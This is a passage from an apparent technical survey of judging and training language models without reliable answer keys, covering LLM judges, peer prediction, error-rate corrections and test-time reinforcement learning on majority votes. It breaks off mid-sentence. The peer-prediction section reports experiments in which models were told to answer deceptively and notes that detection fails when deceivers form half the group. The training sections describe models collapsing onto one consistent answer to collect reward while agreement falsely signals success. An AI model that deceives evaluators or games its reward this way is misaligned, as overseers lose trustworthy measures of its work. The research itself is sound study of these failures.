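The graders were told to work out the answer themselves, check only whether the solution's final answer was right, and return nothing but the scores, so they did not really assess the reasoning either. When Llama-3.1-8B was the only grader, it chose a correct MATH solution 57% of the time if it scored solutions one at a time, and 69% of the time if it saw them in groups of three, with each group in both orders. Comparing solutions may make errors easier to notice. But a grader that sees three solutions can also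 see which answers agree, so part of the gain may come from favoring the most common answer.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction avoids asking anyone whether an answer is good. Economists developed it to encourage honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A model called the expert estimates how likely another participant is to write a particular answer, the target. It then reads a different participant's answer, the source, and estimates again. The source earns

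$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

Suppose the expert first gives a 20% chance that another model will answer 27 dollars. After reading a solution that explains the packs, the expert raises its estimate to 60%, so the solution scores log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If an invented solution lowers the estimate to 10%, it scores −0.69. A program repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores. In the experiments, the expert predicts the full written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, not just the final number.

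The argument for honesty assumes that the other participants answer honestly and that everyone, including the expert, has the same correct picture of how the participants' answers tend to go together. Suppose a source believes *a* but considers writing *b*. The expert's first estimate is the same in either case, so only the second matters. On average, writing *b* costs the source

$$\sum_t P(t \mid a)\,\log\frac{P(t \mid a)}{P(t \mid b)} \;\ge\; 0$$

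This sum is never negative, because the true probabilities get the best average score under a logarithmic rule. A source therefore can't expect to gain by lying when the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for participants with different beliefs, provided the pool is large and everyone's beliefs come from the same distribution. Neither result covers participants that lie together.

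Honesty here means reporting what one believes, even if it is wrong. The three models that answer 25 dollars believe that answer, and each one's solution helps the expert predict the other two. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source still has an advantage, since someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For that to help in the pencil problem, the expert would have to read about whole packs and infer that others will forget them. That seems hard for the smallest expert in the study, which has 135 million parameters.

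Qiu and colleagues mainly tested whether the scores could detect deception. They told some copies of one model to answer deceptively and measured how well the scores identified those copies. An ordinary language-model judge did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. The suggested reason is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies more on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

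This protection depends on most participants being honest. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up half the group or more. The protection worked better with a smaller expert when the group was evenly split.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy, subject by subject, for Llama models of three sizes. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.33 across all non-science subjects and −0.56 in general knowledge. These are averages over many questions, so the mathematics result is stronger evidence that the scores can rank models than that they can identify the best solution to a particular question. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers lowered its accuracy, and training it with rewards from the smallest expert then recovered most of the loss.

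### Models that set problems for one another

In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, repeat the contest with 19 language models. Each model writes 30 problems with answers and attempts everyone else's. A statistical model then estimates each solver's ability *s* and each problem's difficulty *d* from

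$$P(\text{solver is right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

A model's rating combines its ability as a solver with the difficulty of the problems it wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because its problems were the hardest.

The author's answer serves as the reference, but it may be wrong. If any solver disagrees with it, a single judge, GPT-5.4, reads the problem, the author's answer, and the differing answers with their reasoning. It can exclude the problem as badly posed or choose a new reference answer. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems. GPT-5.4 is also a contestant, so it sometimes rules on disputes involving its own answer.

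Xu and colleagues repeated the rulings on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The two judges chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They differed on two problems, and a manual check showed that each judge had been wrong once. Each corrected its mistake after two more attempts and a vote. Comparing the judges couldn't reveal problems on which both had chosen the same wrong answer.

The judges also agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to exclude a problem. This raw agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because exclusions are rare. There were about ten disagreements, nearly as many as the 11 exclusions in the whole contest.

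A wrong ruling affects more than one result, because 18 models attempt each problem. If GPT-5.4 confirms an author's wrong answer, every solver with the right answer loses credit. The problem then looks harder than it is, which raises the author's rating. Xu and colleagues limit the credit an author can earn from a problem when the judge rejects the author's answer, but this doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake as the author. A wrong answer is also not reviewed if all the solvers agree with it.

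### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct, or "critique-resilient", if no other model in the test can make a valid objection to it, so no reference answer is needed. The method relies on checking individual alleged errors, which is often much easier than checking a whole solution. Few people can confirm that a 50-page proof is right, but many more can check whether a counterexample contradicts one of its steps. In the pencil problem, the objection that the shop doesn't sell a third of a pack is enough to reject the 25-dollar answer, however many models gave it.

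Marro and colleagues had eight models judge one another's work in mathematics. One model writes a question and its own answer, and all the others try to find fault with them. If any objection succeeds, the question is discarded. Otherwise another model answers it, and the model that wrote the question either accepts that answer or objects. An objection can point to a specific error or to a gap that makes the answer impossible to check in reasonable time. An answer with the right conclusion can therefore fail because it is poorly explained.

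The two sides may first debate the objection. A panel of models not involved in the dispute then votes on it. A unanimous vote is final, and people decide all other cases. If they can't decide, the result doesn't count.

The guarantee is one-sided. If the adjudicator never upholds a false objection, every upheld objection identifies a real error, but an answer that survives may still contain a mistake that nobody found. Marro and colleagues state this assumption, but a panel of language models may not satisfy it. Models share errors, and people see only the disputes on which the panel disagrees, so nobody reviews a mistake that every panel member makes. If the panel wrongly upholds an objection to the author's own answer, the question and all its results are discarded. If it wrongly upholds an objection to another model's answer, that model loses credit and the question looks harder.

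Marro and colleagues report that the resulting rankings were stable, correlated well with conventional tests, and changed little when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. As with peer marks, this is evidence about ranking models. Surviving objections can be much weaker evidence that a single answer to a hard question is correct. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, no false objection succeeds, and the models find a real error in 60% of the wrong answers. All 20 correct answers survive, but so do 32 wrong ones, so only 38% of the surviving answers are correct.

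## Estimating a judge's error rates with few labels or none

The precision calculations so far started from known error rates. Measuring those rates requires solutions already known to be correct or wrong, which are scarcest on the problems where a judge would be most useful. As a compromise, experts usually label a few hundred solutions while the judge reads thousands.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

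Suppose a judge reads 10,000 solutions by one model and accepts 42% of them. That isn't the model's accuracy, because the judge accepts some wrong solutions and rejects some correct ones. If θ is the share of solutions that are correct, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \theta \times \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \times \text{FPR}$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

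Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, an acceptance rate of 42% means an accuracy of (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6, or 20%. The acceptance rate overstates accuracy in this case, but it understates accuracy for models that are right more than 75% of the time. For example, the same judge accepts only 84% of the solutions of a model that is right 90% of the time.

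The correction divides by the judge's discrimination (TPR minus FPR), so small errors in the measured rates change the estimate more when discrimination is low. Suppose the true accuracy is 40%. If the measured FPR of the judge above is two points too low, the estimate is 42%. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.8, the same error gives an estimate of 50%, and an FPR measured five points too high gives −20%. When discrimination is zero, the judge accepts the same share of solutions whatever the model's accuracy, and the correction divides by zero.

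With unlimited verdicts, and with *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong solutions among the labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/m_0 + \theta^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/m_1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

### How many labels a judge can save

Experts who label 200 randomly chosen solutions could also just count how many are correct, without any judge. Prediction-powered inference starts from that count and uses the verdicts to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

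$$\text{estimate} = \text{accuracy on labelled} + \lambda\,(\text{acceptance rate on all} - \text{acceptance rate on labelled})$$

Suppose 52% of the labelled solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 64% of the labelled solutions but only 60% of the full set. The labelled sample was then probably a little easier than average. The best value of λ, the weight given to the judge-based correction, is about 0.6 here, which lowers the estimated share of correct solutions to 49.5%. If the judge were worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, the best λ would be closer to zero and the estimate closer to the labelled 52%.

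The table gives 95% margins of error, assuming 200 labels, unlimited verdicts and a model that is right half the time. With the labels alone, the margin is ±6.9 points.

| Judge | Discrimination | Correction formula | Labels adjusted with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | 0.6 | ±8.9 points | ±5.5 points |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.7 | 0.2 | ±27 points | ±6.7 points |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.8 | 0.1 | ±49 points | ±6.9 points |

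Even with the best of these judges, the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge equally good on correct and wrong solutions needs a discrimination of at least 0.71 before the formula can beat the labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

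*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on every unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. The paper also shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the labels.

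The saving is limited because labels are now needed to measure how often the judge is wrong, and the judge is wrong at least as often as the model. The saving is often much smaller than half. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 94% of its correct solutions and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right about 90% of the time, yet 100 labels with this judge give only as precise an estimate as about 123 labels without it.

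The proof assumes right-or-wrong marks and labels drawn uniformly at random. It doesn't limit judges on problems that are much easier to check than to solve, such as Sudoku. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain in effective labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, using models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the gain also slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3-70B.

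### Allowing for uncertain error rates

Sometimes we only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this. Experts label a small random sample of solutions to estimate how often the judge flags wrong solutions and how often it flags correct ones. The test uses these rates to calculate how many solutions in a large sample the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit. It then lowers that number to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the rates, and certifies the model only if the judge flags fewer solutions than this lowered number.

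Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 20%, and the judge flags 70% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. The judge would flag 22% of the solutions of a model exactly at the limit. With 100 labels (20 of them for wrong solutions), 10,000 verdicts and a 5% risk of certifying a bad model, the threshold for the share flagged falls to 16.4%. To reach it on average, a model needs a true failure rate of about 10.7%. If the judge's rates were known exactly, a failure rate of 18.9% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the rates the oracle gap. In this example, testing on the 100 labels alone would be better than using the judge, since a failure rate of 13.4% would be low enough. A judge that flags 95% of wrong solutions and 2% of correct ones would raise the passing failure rate to about 17%, which is better than using the labels alone.

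A model at or above the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing, provided that the labels are right, both samples are drawn at random from the same population, and the judge flags wrong solutions more often than correct ones. The proof includes error terms that shrink as the samples grow, so the 5% is only approximate with very few labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best fit both the labels and the verdicts. It keeps each error rate within a range based on the labelled data. For example, if the judge flagged 14 of 20 wrong solutions, the method would only consider values between about 57% and 79% for the share of wrong solutions the judge flags.

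This assumes that the true rates lie in or near those ranges. If they don't, the estimate is biased, which Shen and colleagues accept in exchange for less random variation. The method has no guarantee like that of *Noisy but Valid*. Its theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, and in that case more data doesn't remove the bias from wrong values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Estimating separate rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%.

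### Comparisons on small mathematics tests

Some tests have an answer key but too few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more information from each problem. The tested model also reads pairs of solutions by other models and picks the better one. A second model, such as Gemini 3 Flash, uses these choices to predict whether the tested model solved the problem. The method then adjusts the score by the difference between the prediction from one set of comparisons and the average prediction over many sets.

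Dong and colleagues report more precise scores and more reliable rankings on AIME 2025, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Under their theory, though, the method helps only if the comparisons give information about the marked answer beyond what the problem gives. They argue this holds naturally because the same model produces both. That is doubtful, because separate runs of one model on the same problem are independent, like the samples in self-consistency. Unless the comparisons depend on the answer being marked, the adjustment should add noise instead of removing it.

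### Inferring error rates from agreement

With no labels at all, the remaining evidence is how often judges agree. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for human observers. Applied to judges, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each solution as provisionally true.
2. Estimate each judge's TPR and FPR against those provisional answers.
3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each solution is correct, which gives reliable-looking judges more weight.
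4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

A simple case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, three judges err independently, and each is as good on correct solutions as on wrong ones. If *a* is a judge's accuracy, the agreement between judges 1 and 2 satisfies

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{12} - 1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

and likewise for the other pairs. If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, or else 10%, 20% and 30%. Agreement can't distinguish between these, because reversing every verdict leaves it unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) settles the matter by siding with the majority, which would be wrong on problems that mislead most judges.

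Now suppose all three judges are right 70% of the time, but the first two always make the same mistakes. These two agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third judge 58% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 58% for the third. The shared errors inflate the first two judges' estimated accuracy, so the only independent judge gets almost no weight.

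The resulting probabilities can be far too confident. If nine judges each accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all solutions are correct, the method gives a solution that all nine accept odds of over 260,000 to 1 of being correct. On Kohli's main language-inference test, the nine judges were wrong on 9% of the pairs they agreed on unanimously. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on that test, below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote.

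According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), many later methods account for details such as item difficulty but still assume that votes are independent once those details are known. The paper instead models the dependence between votes directly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses repeated verdicts from one model and allows for correlation between them. This method needs no labels if the model accepts the two kinds of item at sufficiently different rates, but it depends more heavily on its statistical assumptions being right. Neither approach can use votes alone to identify a wrong solution that every judge always accepts.

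### Rankings without labels

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what anyone could learn from verdicts alone, even with unlimited data. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model, each model's acceptance rate lies between the two, and its accuracy is the fraction of the way from the FPR to the TPR. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of model A's solutions and 60% of model B's. If the FPR is 0.3 and the TPR is 0.9, the accuracies are 33% and 50%. If the rates are instead 0.45 and 0.65, the accuracies are 25% and 75%. Without labels, nobody can tell which pair of rates is right, but B is more accurate with either.

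So one judge is enough to recover the ranking, provided that its error rates are the same for every model and its TPR exceeds its FPR. If a judge's rates differ only when it judges itself, two judges and at least four models are enough. With three or more possible marks, even the ranking generally can't be recovered. For example, if model A gets more half marks, while model B gets more full marks and more zeros, their order can depend on how often the judge gives half marks to solutions that deserve full marks.

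The condition of equal error rates is hard to meet, and Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which it fails completely. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, because it counts every correction of its own mistakes as an error.

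### From labelled problems to hard ones

The correction formula allows the base rate to change. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the labelled solutions are more often correct than the new ones, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labelled solutions from the set it is estimating.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models, using two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate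 labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead, the right direction but three times the true gap.

The problem was harder to foresee on the mathematics questions. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's discrimination on their answers (0.40 and 0.52) did not differ significantly. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in the judge's error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

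The rates are also likely to change between easy problems and hard ones. In the study of 15 models as solvers and judges, the TPR fell as problems got harder, and the FPR rose as solvers got stronger. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the labelled problems, and the true accuracy on the hard ones is 20%. If the judge's TPR falls to 0.6 on the hard problems and its FPR stays the same, the corrected estimate is 10%. If its FPR rises to 0.5 and its TPR stays the same, the corrected estimate is 47%. Collecting more verdicts would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

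The safest remedy is to label some of the hard problems. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy separately at each difficulty level of tests such as MATH-500. It compares a judge's scores on labelled solutions with the judge's average score at that level alone, so a judge that is too lenient on hard problems does not inflate the estimate for them. Across eight tests, it reports estimates 2.7 to 11 times as efficient. By its formula, an elevenfold gain requires signals that account for more than 90% of the variation in correctness within a level, which a judge weaker than the model it grades couldn't provide.

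When nobody can label the hard problems, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range instead of a corrected figure, though its protocol has not yet been tested with live judges. The range can be wide. If a judge accepts half of the solutions, and we know only that its TPR is between 0.6 and 0.9 and its FPR between 0.3 and 0.5, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 67%.

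## Training a model on the majority answer

A vote picks an answer and leaves the model unchanged. Test-time reinforcement learning goes further and uses the winning answer to train the model, in place of the answer key. Researchers call such an answer a pseudo-label, because training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the method, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed much the same procedure a month later. It works like this:

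1. The model solves each problem many times, typically 64.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution that ends in this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.
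5. The updated model solves the problems again, and the new answers produce new pseudo-labels.

In the pencil problem, three of the five solutions reach an answer of 25 dollars, so the average reward is 0.6. Each 25-dollar solution scores 0.4 above the average and becomes more likely, while each correct 27-dollar solution scores 0.6 below it and becomes less likely. If all five had agreed, the update would not have changed the model.

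The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the original experiments raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than the original vote. *TTRL* also reports results close to those of training on the same questions with the answer key.

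### Why the most common answer grows

Suppose a model gives only two answers to the pencil problem, 25 dollars in 60% of its attempts and 27 dollars in 40%. A vote among 64 attempts picks 25 about 95% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what rewarding the winner does to its share *p*. If training continued until it had fully absorbed one round of rewards, the new share would be

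$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where β measures how strongly the method holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the share of 25 rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, and reaches 99.9% after ten rounds. The numbers would be the same if 27 had started with the 60%. A real update covers only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% as long as every update raises it and the majority answer never changes.

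Training a model on its majority answers can make it give those answers more often, an effect called sharpening. This can raise the model's score a lot without changing which problems it tends to get right. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with two possible answers each, and gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30. With a single attempt at each problem, it gets 54 right on average. After complete sharpening, it always gives its majority answer and gets 70 right. A vote over enough samples from the original model would achieve the same score without any training.

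He et al. saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own solution instead of agreement with the majority answer. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's preference for the answer it already favored, whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Comparing the gains with a plain vote

The fair comparison for a trained model is therefore a majority vote over the untrained model's answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report both results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

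| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Vote among 16 answers, no training | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| One answer, after TTRL | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

On AIME and AMC, the trained model was no more accurate than a vote, but it used about 1,600 tokens per answer instead of 61,000. The second row also shows that the pseudo-labels become unreliable on hard problems. The vote was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 problems, 51% of AMC problems and 81% of AIME 2024 problems.

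The trained model beat the vote only on MATH-500, by eight points, and part of that gain probably doesn't come from better mathematics. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. A model limited by its mathematics would do best on the easiest ones. More likely, many solutions never reached an answer in the form the marking program expected. Training probably fixed this, since it raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 95.0%. Such a fix would improve votes too, so even the rise from 66.4% to 85.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model learned new mathematics.

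Results from Qwen models are harder to interpret because these models also improve under rewards that carry no information. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the answer key. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

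One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to clipping, a limit on the size of each update, which may strengthen tendencies the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the strings, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. A gain by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is weak evidence for voting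 unless the same model gains less when trained the same way on random rewards.

TTRL does help outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained on MATH-500 in four separate studies:

- from 43.9% to 61.6% in the experiments of Liao and colleagues
- from 40.3% to 57.4% in those of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*
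- from 40.8% to 51.0% in those of Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*
- from 43.9% to 52.1% in those of Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*

It is less clear whether these gains exceed what voting would give. After Wang and colleagues trained this model on its own majority answers, it solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, plus some others. Most of the problems it solved after training were therefore ones the vote had already solved.

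### How wrong majorities can still help

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was correct. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which were not part of this training.

All problems share the same parameters, so rewarding a model's answer to one problem also changes how it behaves on others. Training that makes a model more decisive on 32 problems can make it more decisive in general, which helps wherever its most common answer is right. In a smaller test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems that it mostly got wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The model's most confident solution to those two problems was usually correct.

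For the same solutions, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that the votes would produce and the update that the answer key would produce. They compared the directions of the updates with a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two answer-key updates from different sets of problems had a cosine of only 0.61, because much of each update is specific to its problems. A vote update and an answer-key update had a cosine of 0.60. After correcting for the choice of problems, they found no measurable difference in direction between vote and answer-key updates for any of five models, including two Llama models.

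Wrong labels do so little damage because their errors point in different directions. One wrong majority may teach the model to forget that pencils come in packs, while another teaches it to misuse a formula for triangles. When a batch contains 100 times as many problems, the part that all the updates share grows 100-fold, but unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only about 10-fold. If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, then on average

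$$\text{update} = (1-2\varepsilon) \times \text{update with correct rewards}$$

If 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, the update is 40% as strong but points in the same direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped 30% by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in that direction.

In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, but the batch's update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. That can't fully explain the experiment by He and colleagues, in which almost no problem had a correct majority to offset the wrong ones. But Wilson and colleagues found that on problems with wrong majorities, the answer-key updates shared a direction, while the errors added by the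 votes had almost no common direction. So rewarding the wrong majority may still reinforce whatever the answer-key updates share, perhaps finishing the calculation and stating an answer clearly.

Both explanations concern problems other than the 32 used for practice, where the answers stayed wrong. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much of the improvement depended on votes. The match in direction also holds only for individual updates. Over a whole run, Wilson and colleagues' answer-key training still ended with better votes on new problems, while majority training mainly made single answers more reliable.

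### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

The early gains often disappear with longer training. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, rewards based on the majority answer worked at least as well as rewards based on the answer key on three competition tests. Later, the share of solutions matching the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates but did not prevent it.

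He and colleagues trained models for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems in each update. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems through small, local changes. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems drifted less than half as far from its starting behaviour as the one trained on 512.

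However, a model trained on a small set of problems can still get worse at those problems. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. To anyone without the answer key, the rising agreement would have looked like success.

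Their wider results are more informative because they give each model's accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than at its peak. The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7% → 62.3% | 0.8% → collapsed | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% → 70.9% | 2.4% → 3.3% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
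| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0% → 79.5% | 6.1% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2% → 77.9% | 8.0% → 15.2% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3% → 57.4% | 0.3% → collapsed | 43.5% → collapsed |

All five models improved on MATH-500. The failures came from the weaker models, on the hardest test and on a large multiple-choice test, where wrong answers can easily match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found even less stability over long runs. Of the models and subjects it tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH kept its performance under majority rewards. In the study by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a version further trained on example solutions improved before collapsing.

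Lin and colleagues tracked three models' results on individual problems through training. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably before training and newly learned only 0.7%. Accuracy fell on another 21.6%, which the models could initially solve. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1% even though only 0.4% of the problems counted as newly learned.

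For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues count 53.8% of the problems as degraded and describe the damage as irreversible. Yet the model's accuracy rose to 52.1%. If it could no longer solve any of the degraded problems, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Either the model still solved many of them some of the time, or the 53.8% and 52.1% figures come from different stages of training.

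The study's more useful finding is that early in training, the majority answer to many problems keeps changing and is sometimes correct. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples during this phase, but in only 3.3% once the majority had settled. Lin and colleagues call this early phase the correct-answer extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. The flip rate can be measured without an answer key, and it falls before accuracy does. But it also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a low flip rate alone does not show that training is going wrong.

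### How collapse spreads between problems

The damage must spread from one problem to another, because repeated training on the same problem can't explain why larger sets are more dangerous. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 600 updates covered each problem in the 32-problem set 600 times, but each problem in the largest set only about once, which left little chance for training on a problem to make its own wrong answer more common.

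A model rewarded for matching its own majority answer can earn the full reward by giving the same answer, such as 7, to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reported a milder form of this, in which the model wrote mostly orderly reasoning but then put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box. Its performance on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, probably because its reasoning was still intact.

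In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding (2026) describes how such a habit could take over. (A different Ding studied agreement in GPT-4.1.) Suppose there are *N* problems with two possible answers each. Some parameters each affect only one problem, while a shared parameter moves all the answers in the same direction. Each problem supplies 1/*N* of the training signal, so with more problems each answer takes longer to settle. The shared parameter receives the signal from every problem, so its growth doesn't slow down. A small random imbalance toward one answer can therefore keep growing while the problems remain undecided, which with three samples per vote means until the leading answer's share on each problem passes about 79%.

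Collapse occurs when the shared habit grows large enough to change answers before they settle. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

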